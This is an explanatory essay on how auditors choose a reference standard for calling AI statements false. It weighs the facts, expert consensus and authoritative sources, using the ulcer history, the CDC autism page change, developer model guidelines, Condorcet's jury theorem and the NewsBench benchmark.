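# Whose Facts? Reference Standards for Judging AI Statements False When the Truth Is Contested

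## What an auditor needs before calling an AI statement false

AI systems such as chatbots and search assistants make statements about medicine, law, history and nearly everything else people ask about. Some of those statements are false, and many people have reasons to find out which. Developers score their models on benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with a fixed answer key. Regulators and courts may have to decide whether a company's product misinformed somebody. Independent evaluators compare how often different systems get things wrong. Anyone who checks an AI system's statements and issues verdicts on them is acting as an auditor.

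To judge whether an AI statement is false, an auditor needs a reference standard to compare it with. There are three main candidates. The first is the facts themselves, as best anyone can establish them. The second is expert consensus, meaning broad agreement among people with recognised competence in the field. The third is an authoritative source named in advance, such as a textbook or a health agency's website, whose contents the auditor treats as settling the matter. The three agree on most claims, so the choice usually makes little difference. When they disagree, the same statement can be true by one standard and false by another, and the auditor may prefer to withhold a verdict.

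Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), in which researchers at Oxford University and OpenAI examine how society might hold AI systems to a standard of not stating falsehoods.

### From a statement to a verdict

Suppose an AI system had existed in 1985 and, when asked about stomach ulcers, had replied that a bacterium causes most of them and that antibiotics can cure them. The medical history in this example is real.

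The reply makes two claims in one sentence. The auditor has to extract them and judge each separately, because one could be true and the other false. Evans and colleagues recommend this procedure even for a whole book by an AI system, but the auditor must read each claim in the context of the earlier ones, which can change its meaning or expose a contradiction. If the auditor then reports falsehoods as a share of all claims, a developer can improve the figure by having the system add many obviously true ones.

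Next the auditor has to decide what the claim means. In the claim that a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers, "stomach ulcers" could mean peptic ulcers in general, as it often does in everyday speech, and those include sores in the duodenum, just below the stomach. "Most" needs a date and a place. When the Nobel Assembly (2005) awarded the medicine prize for the discovery, it attributed more than 90% of duodenal ulcers and up to 80% of gastric (stomach) ulcers to the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. *Peptic Ulcer Disease* (2024), a review in the medical journal JAMA, reports that only about 42% of ulcer patients have the infection, and that aspirin or other anti-inflammatory painkillers are a cause in about 36%. An auditor could reasonably mark the claim false for patients in 2024, but by the Nobel Assembly's figures it is true for patients in 1985, which is what the imagined user wanted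 to know.

When a sentence stays ambiguous even after this work, Evans and colleagues suggest scoring every plausible reading. If listeners would take the sentence in sense *i* with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, and the claim in that sense has accuracy *a<sub>i</sub>* between 0 and 1, the sentence scores *p*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub> and so on. The weights depend on how listeners understand the sentence, not on what the developer meant, because the aim is to keep listeners from being deceived.

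The auditor compares the claim with the reference standard and issues a verdict only after interpreting the claim. Keeping these steps separate helps several evaluators judge more consistently, because they can all start from the same reading. It also lets outsiders see which decision was made at each step, and lets a developer of auditing tools automate one step before the other. Not every claim needs the same effort. Evans and colleagues envision a tiered system, with cheap software at the bottom that anyone could run on a mildly suspicious statement and an exhaustive investigation at the top for the few cases that justify the cost.

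A verdict can be mistaken. For example, benchmark answer keys contain errors, and a model loses the point when it correctly answers a question whose listed answer is wrong.

### What makes a claim false

To call a verdict mistaken, an auditor needs a notion of truth that does not depend on verdicts. Evans and colleagues use one in which the statement "S" is true if and only if S. In the standard philosophical example, which they cite, "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. They call this a minimal, common-sense view and intend it to be compatible with a range of more ambitious theories of truth.

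Applied to the ulcer claim, the formula looks almost empty. "A bacterium causes most stomach ulcers" is true if and only if a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers. The formula doesn't mention doctors, textbooks or auditors, because whether the claim is false depends on what happens in people's stomachs. People use biopsies, drug trials, expert panels and reference books to find out, but any of these can mislead them, so a claim can be true even when every competent person alive calls it false.

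An auditor can call an AI system's statement false without knowing what the system believes. Evans and colleagues separate truthfulness from honesty. A perfectly truthful system states S only if S is true, whereas an honest one states S only if it believes S. An auditor checking only for falsity therefore does not have to determine whether a language model has beliefs, and there is no agreed method for doing so.

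The drawback is that the formula gives the auditor no help in finding out whether S. That is the job of the reference standard.

### The ulcer claim under each standard

By the early 1980s most gastroenterologists held that excess acid was the main cause of peptic ulcers. They had respectable reasons, which Thagard (1997) reconstructs in *Ulcers and Bacteria I*. People with more acid got more ulcers, acid-reducing drugs healed them, and physicians believed the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive there for long. The dictum "no acid — no ulcer" prevailed for most of the twentieth century, according to *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*, an article in the Medical Journal of Australia. Researchers had also considered a bacterial cause but dropped it in mid-century, prematurely in the view of Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer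 disease*.

Two Australian physicians, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, challenged this view in *Unidentified curved bacilli in the stomach of patients with gastritis* (1984). They examined biopsies from 100 consecutive patients, found the bacteria in 58, including almost all of those with ulcers, and concluded that the organism "may be an important factor" in the disease. Many colleagues were unimpressed. Thagard recounts that Martin Blaser, an infectious disease specialist who later became a leading researcher on the bacterium, told an interviewer that a 1983 talk by Marshall was "the most preposterous thing I'd ever heard".

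An auditor in 1985 would have reached different verdicts depending on the standard:

| Reference standard | What the auditor consults in 1985 | Verdict on the bacterium claim | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts, as best anyone can establish them | The 100-patient study, set against the evidence for acid | Not established either way | New evidence |
| Expert consensus | The prevailing view among gastroenterologists | False | Experts changing their minds |
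| Authoritative source | A medical textbook that follows the accepted view | False | A new edition, or a different choice of source |
| None (verdict withheld) | Signs that the question is open | No verdict | The question closing |

An auditor who judged the claim directly against the facts in 1985 would not have called it true. The 1984 study showed a correlation, and the paper acknowledged that a study of that kind could not prove cause and effect. Better evidence came later. In a trial that Marshall's group published in 1988, ulcers returned within a year in 84% of the patients who still had the infection and in 21% of those who did not. In 1994 a consensus panel of the US National Institutes of Health concluded, in *Helicobacter pylori in peptic ulcer disease*, that infected ulcer patients need antimicrobial drugs. In 1985, judging against the facts would only have kept the auditor from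 confidently calling a true claim false.

An auditor also has to establish what the consensus was. The Nobel Assembly says that in 1982 stress and lifestyle were the accepted major causes of peptic ulcers. On Thagard's account, medicine had by then largely moved from stress to acid, though stress was still considered a possible indirect cause. The AI system's claim is false by either account, so the discrepancy doesn't matter here, but it would for a claim about stress. To withhold a verdict, the auditor would first have had to notice that the question was open, and in 1985 few gastroenterologists would have told them so.

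Even "true in fact" is a judgement people make on today's evidence. They have far better grounds for it than anyone had for the opposite view in 1985, but they still rely on trials and experts.

### Separating falsity from blame

It would seem harsh to penalise a system for repeating in 1985 what every gastroenterologist then believed. To address this, Evans and colleagues start from falsehoods and arrive in two steps at a standard an institution could enforce.

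Society often does not know what is false, so "Truthful AI" argues that a workable rule has to target statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, which it calls suspected falsehoods. How likely is too likely depends on the setting and on how the system expressed itself. A statement that is more likely true than false can still fail if the system expressed far more confidence in it than the evidence allowed.

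The other step concerns what the system could have known. A negligent falsehood is a suspected falsehood that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as one, regardless of why it made the statement. To judge this, the auditor considers what information the system had, how well AI systems of the time could understand the topic, and what standards of evidence apply in the field.

Evans and colleagues use the term "ground truth process" for any procedure for deciding whether a statement is unacceptably likely to be false. It might use a small group of experts, a decentralised body of contributors like Wikipedia's, a prediction market (where people bet on the answer), or a set of AI systems. They acknowledge that, despite the name, the process produces only an estimate. They recommend that the developer be able to present evidence for the system's statement, and that evaluators mark many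 of their judgements as provisional and keep re-examining them.

Evaluators may use everything known at the time of the evaluation, including discoveries made after the AI system made the statement. Negligence depends only on the information the system had, or should have had, at the time of the statement. One test is to put other AI systems in the same position. Suppose a system that sells hats claims they block almost all ultraviolet light when they block only one band of it. The claim was negligent if nearly every comparable system would have given a more accurate answer or admitted ignorance. Another test is to have both the evaluators and a panel of benchmark AI systems score the statement for accuracy, and to call it negligent if both scores fall below a set threshold. Neither test makes allowances for a particularly weak system, since that would reward companies for deploying them.

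The ulcer case shows that whether a statement is false does not settle whether the system was negligent in making it. A system that named acid as the main cause in 1985 stated a falsehood, and an evaluator today would score the statement low. The statement was not negligent, however, because any benchmark system with the literature of 1985 would have scored it high. A system that named a bacterium stated a truth, but the definitions make its statement a negligent falsehood, because evaluators in 1985 and other AI systems with access to the same journals would have found it very likely false. Evans and colleagues accept that evaluators will make such errors; they target suspected falsehoods in order to reduce actual ones. The system that named a bacterium could have protected itself by reporting that one study of 100 patients pointed to a bacterium and that most specialists disagreed, because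 their scheme penalises overconfidence on questions the evaluators cannot settle and allows cautious dissent.

### Four kinds of contested claim

People contest claims for different reasons, and the reason affects which reference standards are of any use.

Sometimes experts disagree. Evans and colleagues give the example of how common life is in the observable universe, on which well-informed people hold confident, incompatible views without any of them making an obvious error. An auditor then has no consensus to apply, and relying on an authoritative source would only mean taking one side.

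In other cases, such as the cause of ulcers now, the experts agree but much of the public disagrees with them. Many people still blame stress or spicy food, according to The Irish Times' *Digesting the history of stomach ulcers and how science makes progress* (2022), decades after specialists began to blame bacteria. An auditor has ample evidence for a verdict in such cases but should expect complaints about it.

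An official body can also disagree with the experts. The website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used to state that studies had found no link between vaccines and autism. *Cuidado con las afirmaciones falsas de los CDC sobre vacunas y autismo* (Rubio, 2026) reports that on 19 November 2025 the agency changed the page to say that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not based on evidence. The scientific consensus had not changed, and the World Health Organization restated it that December, according to *El movimiento antivacunas en EU pasa de las teorías de la conspiración* (Expansión, 2026). *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* (Funk, 2026) reports that the CDC revised the page again in July 2026 but kept the disputed description. For an auditor who had named that page as the authoritative source, the November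 change made "vaccines do not cause autism" an unsupported statement.

Finally, the meaning of a term may be unsettled, as with "biggest" in the statement that Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world. Everest is the tallest, but other mountains have a larger volume. If, hypothetically, nine in ten listeners took "biggest" to mean tallest, the statement would score about 0.9 under the weighting that Evans and colleagues propose. Measuring the mountain again would not resolve a dispute over that score, because the parties already agree on the facts about the mountain.

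## The case for judging against the facts themselves

The main argument for judging against the facts is that agreement among specialists does not make a claim true, as the ulcer example showed. An auditor checking whether a claim is false should ask what the evidence shows, and count the experts' agreement as part of that evidence.

People who defend the other standards usually do so on the grounds that those standards track the facts. They recommend expert consensus because specialists are more often right than anyone else, or a health agency's website because the agency has checked its contents. An official source also makes verdicts predictable, but few people would want that if the source were usually wrong.

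Wrong verdicts can damage AI systems in a way they don't damage human speakers, because developers can train on them. Evans and colleagues list optimising a system to score well among the uses of truthfulness evaluation. If evaluators penalise every departure from the accepted view, the system learns to repeat that view even where it is wrong. A doctor who doubted the acid theory in 1985 could publish and wait, but an AI system trained this way would stop raising the doubt with all of its users at once. Researchers who then used the system to survey what is known would get the prevailing opinion back and might mistake it for independent support. Evans and colleagues worry that poorly chosen standards could gradually make human beliefs harder to change in this way, so they want rules that permit and even encourage AI systems to propose alternative theories.

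### Estimating the facts

Judging against the facts is difficult because auditors cannot look the facts up and have to estimate them. Such estimates are routine for some claims. If an AI system predicts the weather in a city on a particular day next year, evaluators can work out their own probability from past weather there and compare it with the system's prediction.

On a scientific question, expert opinion is often the best evidence an auditor has, and an auditor who judges against the facts will normally follow it. But other evidence can outweigh it. Suppose specialists agree that a claim is false, and that they are right 95% of the time when they agree, which gives odds of 19 to 1 in their favour. A new trial then produces a result that is 40 times more likely if they are wrong than if they are right. The odds are now 40 to 19 against them, so the claim has a probability of about 68%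 and the auditor should stop calling it false. An auditor who uses expert consensus as the standard would have to keep calling it false until the specialists changed their minds.

The calculation assumes that the specialists had not yet considered the trial. If they have read it and remain unpersuaded, that is a sign that the trial is weaker than it looks. An auditor who forgets this will overrule experts too often.

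Because estimates can be wrong, much of Evans and colleagues' proposal concerns what happens after a verdict. The evaluators should hear evidence from the developer and, in at least some cases, explain in detail how they reached their decision and publish as much of the exchange as possible. They should keep re-examining provisional verdicts even if no AI system has made further statements on the topic, because one bad precedent could otherwise permanently deter AI systems from repeating a claim that may be true. If a penalised claim later turns out to be true, the evaluators could remove or reverse the penalty where feasible.

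A provisional verdict can still justify a penalty, but evaluators cannot later cite it as a reason to ignore new evidence.

### Courts, Wikipedia and prediction markets

Evans and colleagues discuss several existing institutions but do not choose one to do this work, and they warn against relying too heavily on any single analogy.

Courts let each party argue its case and appeal, which suits a developer with money at stake and evidence to present. But courts tend to follow precedent, and Evans and colleagues do not want earlier verdicts to weigh heavily in judgements about truth. Wikipedia contributors don't need a central body to approve each change, so they can add new information quickly and draw on many kinds of expertise.

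Prediction markets give people a financial reason to be right. Evans and colleagues sketch a central, subsidised market that both AI systems and evaluators would treat as a trusted source. Evaluators would keep submitting questions that bear on the statements they have to judge. A change in the market's probabilities would prompt them to reopen an earlier verdict, so they could notice with little effort when the likely answer had changed.

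But a market eventually has to pay out, so somebody must decide the answer. A bet on whether a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers might pay according to the finding of a named medical panel. Traders would then be predicting the panel's finding, and the market would be only as close to the facts as the panel was. This matters much less for questions that a measurement will settle, such as next month's rainfall.

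### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

AI developers have also had to decide how far a model should defer to official bodies. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, describes the values and behaviour the company wants from them. In the text as of June 2026, Anthropic wants Claude's confidence in a claim to follow evidence and sound reasoning, even where the result is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". It also wants Claude to disagree with experts when there is good reason to, and it considers it dishonest to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy.

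Under that clause, Claude should have kept saying that vaccines do not cause autism after the CDC changed its website in November 2025, because the evidence had not changed. An auditor who had named the website as the authoritative source would have penalised Claude for behaving as its developer intends. Claude could still misread the evidence and reject a correct official position, so outside auditors would still have to check its claims. Anthropic also defines "truthful" as sincerely asserting only what Claude believes to be true. Evans and colleagues would call this honesty, which does not guarantee that a system's statements are true.

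OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which the company calls its formal framework for model behaviour in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). OpenAI revised it on 29 October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the revision removed most of the detailed guidance on style but kept some firmer criteria, including that the model should approach questions objectively. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer one from what a person seems to want to hear. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the revised framework also calls for models to be transparent about what they know and do not know.

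Anthropic's clause concerns pressure from official bodies, while OpenAI's rule on objectivity, as Infobae describes it, concerns pressure from the user. Objectivity alone does not tell a model what to do when an agency disagrees with the evidence, because some people would call it objective to report the agency's position and others to weigh the evidence afresh. An earlier version of the Model Spec, published in February 2025, encouraged discussion of disputed subjects. Reason's *AI Should Empower People to Explore, Debate, and Create Without Arbitrary Restrictions* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement at the time that it encouraged thoughtful answers to politically sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda". Encouraging a model to discuss a claim still does not determine which answer it should give as true.

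In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi contrasts the two companies' documents, describing OpenAI's principles as rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis as being on character. He thinks the October revision may have widened this difference. Outsiders can more easily check whether a model followed a rule than whether it judged evidence well. Both companies warn that their models do not always behave as the documents describe, so neither document is evidence of what the models do.

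### Truthful or only credible

Joe Collman, a critic of the Truthful AI proposal, argues that an institution may aim at truthfulness but cannot require it, because it cannot measure it. He distinguishes a truthful AI system, which makes only true statements, from a credible one, which rarely states egregious untruths. On his account, a certifying body or complaints panel can require only what it judges to be credibility. Developers would then meet the standard most efficiently by optimising for credibility, which may not mean optimising for truth. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stands for once people aim at it.

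Developers' own tests have the same limitation. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents evaluations that measure how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec, which covers honesty and factuality among many other subjects. In any test of factuality, an answer passes if the grader or the answer key counts it as factual. The gap between passing the test and being factual widens where the AI system understands the topic better than its graders.

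Collman's hardest example is what he calls a cherished illusion, a false belief that almost everyone holds and strongly wants to keep. Suppose 95% of people believe such a claim and find the alternative horrible to contemplate, and one company's AI system correctly denies it. Collman does not expect the company to resist the public outcry, and he thinks standards committees would give in too. He thinks a decentralised institution would do little better, because its members would face the same pressures. The damage could then spread, because people expect an AI system to be consistent, and a system that has to defend one false claim consistently will need others to support it.

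If Collman is right, "judging against the facts" may really mean judging by whatever the auditor believes. This is hard to deny if we look only at a single day's verdicts. An auditor cannot sincerely mark a claim true while believing it false, so that day's verdicts would be the same under either standard.

Judging against the facts lets a developer challenge a verdict by arguing that the auditor is mistaken, and the auditor has to answer the argument. If the standard were the auditor's belief, the developer could complain only that the auditor had misreported that belief.

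### A verdict on the climate record

Judging against the facts themselves would matter in a dispute over a US government report. According to SciTechDaily's *Leading Climate Scientist Rebuts “Factually Incorrect” US Government Climate Claims* (2026), a July 2025 report by the US Department of Energy cited research by the climate scientist Benjamin Santer but made the opposite claim. The article carries a text from the University of East Anglia, where Santer is an honorary professor, so it gives his side. The dispute concerns a pattern of temperature change that scientists treat as a fingerprint of human influence on the climate. Greenhouse gases warm the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, and cool the stratosphere above it. Santer and three colleagues say that satellites have observed this pattern and that it agrees with climate models' estimates. They published a rebuttal of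 the department's claim in the journal AGU Advances.

Suppose that in August 2025 an AI system told a user that satellite measurements show a human fingerprint in the atmosphere. Two auditors who found the department's report convincing both mark the claim false. The developer objects and sends each of them the research by Santer that the department cited.

One auditor follows a rule that the auditor's judgement is final. This auditor might read the research and change their mind, but the rule doesn't require it and the developer can't insist on it. The other auditor treats the verdict as provisional and has to consider the evidence. This auditor reads the research and finds that Santer concluded the opposite of what the department used his work to support.

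That does not prove the AI system's claim, since Santer could be wrong, but it does weaken the support for the verdict, so the auditor suspends the penalty and checks the satellite data. If the data support Santer, the auditor reverses the verdict, and the developer has no reason to train the system to stop making the claim. The other auditor started with the same belief and made the same mistake, but leaves the penalty in place, and the next version of the system may well repeat the department's error.

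The correction was easy here because the developer could point to existing research, but it could still come too late for some purposes. On the day the department's report appeared, the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed to reverse its 2009 endangerment finding, the ruling that gave it legal authority to regulate greenhouse gas emissions. By the time SciTechDaily reported the rebuttal in May 2026, the Trump administration had moved ahead with revoking the finding. A developer would have had to wait longer to correct the ulcer claim, because the trial evidence came only in 1988.

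### Whether reversible penalties protect dissent

A developer deciding how to train a system will care how likely a reversal is, as well as whether one is possible. Suppose evaluators mark a confident dissenting claim false and impose a penalty of 1. The claim has probability *p* of being true. If it is true, the evaluators have probability *r* of eventually discovering this and reversing the penalty in full. The expected penalty is 1 − *pr*. With *p* at 0.9 and *r* at 0.8, it is 0.28, compared with 1 if the verdict were final.

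So reversibility removes nearly three quarters of the cost of dissent in this example. But repeating the accepted view costs nothing, because the evaluators believe it today, and if they later change their minds, the statement will probably still not count as negligent. A developer who cared only about penalties would still train the system to conform. Collman's objection therefore still partly holds, and it gets stronger the longer a refund takes.

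Evans and colleagues would also allow a system to express views that the evaluators reject, if it words them cautiously. In their example, a system says that the Earth seems flat to it but that almost every scientist disagrees. They suggest that evaluators could also require a system that contradicts the consensus to state the consensus position. They recognise that constant caveats would irritate users, and expect this to give developers a reason to use them sparingly.

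Collman doubts that caution is always harmless. If an AI system that users know to be well informed says it has no idea whether something is true, they may reasonably infer that the matter is more doubtful than they had thought. Also, if the system is right 80% of the time when it says it has very low confidence, users will learn to read "very low confidence" as about 80%.

This leaves a conflict for a system that has good grounds for being 90% sure of a claim the evaluators reject. If it reports its confidence accurately, it risks a penalty for overconfidence. If it hedges enough to satisfy the evaluators, it reports less confidence than its evidence supports, which Anthropic's clause on calibration is meant to prevent. Evaluators can ease the conflict by examining the system's evidence before they penalise it, at least when the system or its developer can provide it.

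Auditors can also measure how often their verdicts are wrong. An auditor could draw 100 past verdicts at random and give them to different reviewers with more time and money. If the reviewers overturned six, the auditor could estimate that roughly 6% of all its verdicts contain errors that a fuller investigation can find. Developers could use that figure when deciding how much weight to give a verdict in training. The exercise would not catch errors that come from a widely held false belief, because the new reviewers would probably hold it too.

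## The case for judging against expert consensus

The two auditors in the climate example went wrong because they found a technical report convincing. If they had asked what climate scientists agree on, they would probably have accepted the AI system's claim. Most auditors cannot weigh the evidence on most subjects, but they can often find out what experts have concluded. The main argument for using expert consensus as the standard is that it will mislead auditors less often than their own reading would.

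### Why auditors need experts

In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can decide between two specialists who contradict each other. Much of a technical argument consists of what he calls esoteric statements, which only someone trained in the field can assess. The novice also struggles to judge how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. If one specialist answers every objection and the other does not, Goldman accepts this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first has greater expertise. He is warier of quick, smooth answers, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses give them too. Language models write fluently whether or not they are right, so an auditor who lets an AI system argue its case should be at least as wary.

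Novices can also consider each specialist's credentials, how many other experts agree with them, and who pays for the research. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company sponsors. He thinks track records may be the best clue, because novices can often check predictions they could not have made themselves. For example, only specialists can work out today whether a solar eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check.

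Track records also show where expert opinion deserves no special weight. Mizrahi argues that an expert's judgement is evidence only if experts are significantly more likely than novices to be right, and suggests that political pundits failed this test in the Brexit vote. An auditor could reasonably defer to astronomers about eclipses without treating agreement among pundits as settling an election forecast.

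*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues against Goldman that novices cannot reliably use such clues to choose between experts who disagree. If so, an auditor should be reluctant to take sides in an expert dispute. The argument is much weaker where nearly all the experts agree.

### What agreement adds

Condorcet's jury theorem shows why agreement among experts can be more reliable than any one expert's opinion. Suppose 11 experts judge a claim independently, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right whenever at least six of them are. The probability of this is the sum, from *k* = 6 to *k* = 11, of C(11, *k*) × 0.7<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.3<sup>11−*k*</sup>, where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* experts from 11. The sum is about 92%.

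The gain shrinks if the experts' errors are correlated. This would happen if some of the 11 took their opinion from the same textbook, which is also right 70% of the time, while the rest judged independently.

| Experts who follow the textbook | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| 3 of 11 | 86% |
| 5 of 11 | 73% |
| 6 or more of 11 | 70% |

If six of the 11 experts follow the textbook, they always form the majority, so the auditor learns no more from the panel's verdict than from the textbook. The theorem also implies that a majority can be less reliable than a single expert. If each expert is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because the whole field shares a misconception, the majority of 11 independent experts is right only about 25% of the time. In *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, the philosopher Boaz Miller notes that it is unclear which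 real groups meet the theorem's conditions, or how anyone could tell.

The 92% applies before the auditor knows how the experts voted. Once the votes are known, the margin matters, because each vote on one side cancels one on the other. If the claim started at even odds, a vote of six to five in its favor makes it 70% likely to be true, the same as if one expert had endorsed it. A vote of nine to two raises the odds to (7/3)<sup>7</sup>, or about 377 to 1. An auditor therefore has good reason to ask for much more than a bare majority.

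Goldman gives a more general test of whether a second expert adds anything. The second expert's agreement multiplies the odds that the first is right by the probability of agreeing when the first is right, divided by the probability of agreeing when the first is wrong. A follower who agrees 80% of the time in both cases leaves the odds unchanged. A colleague who agrees 90% of the time when the first expert is right and 60% when the first is wrong multiplies them by 1.5, which would raise a 70% probability to about 78%. A fully independent expert of equal skill would raise it to about 84%.

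Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle is not generally true and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Miller raises the more practical difficulty that scientists criticise each other's work and rely on each other's results, so their opinions are far from independent, yet large groups that divide the work in this way often do better than people working alone. Goldman's test can accommodate part of this, because a scientist who looks for flaws in a colleague's reasons and finds none might have found one, and is therefore partly independent.

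### Telling knowledge from mere agreement

People can agree for reasons that have little to do with the truth. In 1956 leading geneticists hid their major disagreements about safe doses of atomic radiation in a consensus report they drafted for the US National Academy of Sciences. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim the subject and thought the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty. Miller's *When is consensus knowledge based?*, which takes the case from the historian John Beatty, argues that an outsider should trust a consensus only when shared knowledge is the best explanation for it.

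Miller proposes three conditions for this. The experts must mean the same things by their terms and share basic standards of evidence, since otherwise they may only appear to agree. Several different kinds of evidence must seem to support the conclusion, with no contrary evidence that the group has ignored or suppressed. The group must also be socially diverse. Each condition is a matter of degree, and Miller does not say how fully a field must meet it.

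He defends the last condition with a thought experiment in which population studies and chemical analyses of smoke all suggest that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, and researchers agree that it doesn't. Someone then discovers that tobacco companies supported every study. The discovery adds no evidence about smoke or lungs, but it provides a better explanation for the agreement. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga disagrees that diversity is necessary in principle, and thinks more rigorous methods of assessing evidence could serve the same purpose. For an auditor, though, diversity has the advantage that a novice can investigate it, since finding out who paid for a study takes no training in toxicology.

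In *Why Should We Trust Science?*, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes gives two reasons to trust scientists that fit these conditions. Scientists spend their careers studying the world, as plumbers spend theirs on plumbing, and society can judge both by their results. Scientists also check each other's claims through peer review, conferences and later attempts to build on published work, which makes it harder for one person's biases to prevail. On this view, an auditor who defers to a consensus relies on this checking as much as on the ability of individual scientists.

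Even so, unrelated influences can push a diverse group towards the same mistake. Miller points out that an influential 1954 paper, accepted physiology and drug companies' commercial interests all supported the acid theory of ulcers.

### Measuring a consensus

An auditor who wants to use expert consensus as a standard has to establish what the consensus is, and the most direct way is to ask the experts. Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, proposes that a claim is safe from being overturned when at least 95% of a large, international and diverse scientific community would call it a scientific fact. He says that no claim meeting this test has ever been overturned, but this is hard to check because nobody polled most scientific communities of the past.

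In *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* (2024), Vickers, Adamo and colleagues tested a way to run such polls by asking scientists how far they agreed that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. According to Durham University's *Professor Peter Vickers uncovers new method to measure global scientific consensus* (2024), 6,807 scientists in 12 countries answered, which took them about ten seconds. The response rate was 33.9%, which the university calls a record for large global surveys of scientists. Even at that rate, a survey could overstate agreement. If 95% of respondents agreed with a claim but only 80% of nonrespondents did, the true figure would be about 85%.

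The wording of the question matters too. Coda Story describes an earlier trial in which Vickers asked colleagues about the colour of grass. They presumably agreed about what grass looks like, but some replied that grass has an objective colour and others that colour exists only in perception, which left the data almost worthless.

An auditor can measure consensus by counting what researchers publish instead of polling them. Oreskes classified abstracts from a database search for "global climate change" and found none that were climate-sceptical. This method requires a lot of reading and some subjective judgement. The sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman tried to avoid both with an algorithm that finds clusters in the citations between papers, assuming that authors usually cite work they agree with. Critics replied that separating approving citations from disapproving ones produces different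 clusters, and that doing so requires human judgement.

Assessment panels such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change produce written statements that an auditor can quote. Oreskes reports that the climate panel seeks geographical, national, racial and gender diversity in its writing teams, and that the US National Academy of Sciences tries to include a range of viewpoints. But according to Miller's survey of the debate, the philosopher Miriam Solomon argues that consensus conferences of the US National Institutes of Health were usually held either too early, when the evidence could not support a conclusion, or too late, when it was already clear. Others reply that such conferences answer policy questions that ordinary research does not address.

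These methods can give different results for the same claim, and so can different thresholds. *Multidisciplinary approach to COVID-19 and cancer*, a consensus document from Argentinian medical societies, used anonymous rounds of questions and a threshold of more than 60% agreement. A claim with 80% support would count as a consensus under that threshold but fall well short of Vickers's. Methodologists also disagree about which procedure is best. In *Expert opinion in decision-making*, 11 methodologists ranked the rigour of six methods for consulting experts. Agreement between their rankings was 0.04 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), although a group this small cannot establish much.

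The choice of experts can matter more than the threshold. Goldman says that even if creationist scientists outnumbered evolutionary ones, he would not advise a novice to side with them, because he assumes creationists depend more on their leaders' opinions. A whole discipline can also exaggerate its evidence to win funding, and polling more of its members will not correct this. In *Gregory Lewis and Oliver Habryka trusting experts*, Lewis recommends always moving one's view towards an idealised consensus, which involves identifying the groups of experts most relevant to a question and weighting them accordingly. An auditor who does this should publish the weights, since a developer cannot otherwise tell whether a verdict reflects the experts' opinions or the auditor's choice of experts.

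### NewsBench

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for AI answers about politics and current events. It relies on small groups of experts rather than surveys of thousands of scientists, which nobody conducts about the week's news. Forum AI, which evaluates AI systems, built the benchmark with 3,135 prompts and plans to replace about 500 of them each month. NewsBench scores each answer's factual accuracy, sources and political neutrality.

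The experts come in two tiers. Tier 1 experts are senior journalists, policy experts, intelligence professionals and government leaders, who set the standards and decide difficult cases. Tier 2 experts are specialists, such as an investigative reporter who has covered one beat for decades, who apply the standards to particular answers. The organisers choose panels with a range of professional and intellectual backgrounds so that the standards do not reflect one faction's preferences. They interviewed Tier 1 experts about how they judge political information, turned the interviews into guidelines, and had Tier 2 experts test and help revise them until agreement between raters stopped improving. Tier 2 specialists led the drafting of the guidelines for factual accuracy, where the work resembles ordinary fact-checking.

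An AI model first extracts the claims from an answer and discards any that are vague, compound, dependent on their context or unfaithful to the original. Two or more Tier 2 experts then judge each claim separately. They see the prompt, the full answer and its date, so they can judge the claim by the information available at the time. They mark a claim false only if clear evidence contradicts it. All other claims count as true, including ambiguous ones and those on which people legitimately disagree.

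This rule protects AI systems from penalties in open disputes, but it changes what "true" means. If experts are evenly divided on a question, two AI systems could give opposite answers and both pass. An invented detail that nobody can check could also pass. A high score therefore shows that little in an answer clearly contradicts the evidence, which is weaker than showing that the evidence supports the answer.

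Even with this rule, the experts often disagreed. Wilde and colleagues measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was 0.39 for factual accuracy on the final test set, compared with 0.72 for neutrality and 0.83 for the type of source. Most of the disagreement was about how strictly to apply the standard. For example, raters could agree on how many governments had criticised the UN Security Council and still differ over whether that justified writing "most states".

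In NewsBench, a Tier 1 expert decides the label when Tier 2 experts disagree. The reference standard for the hardest claims is therefore one senior person's judgement rather than expert consensus.

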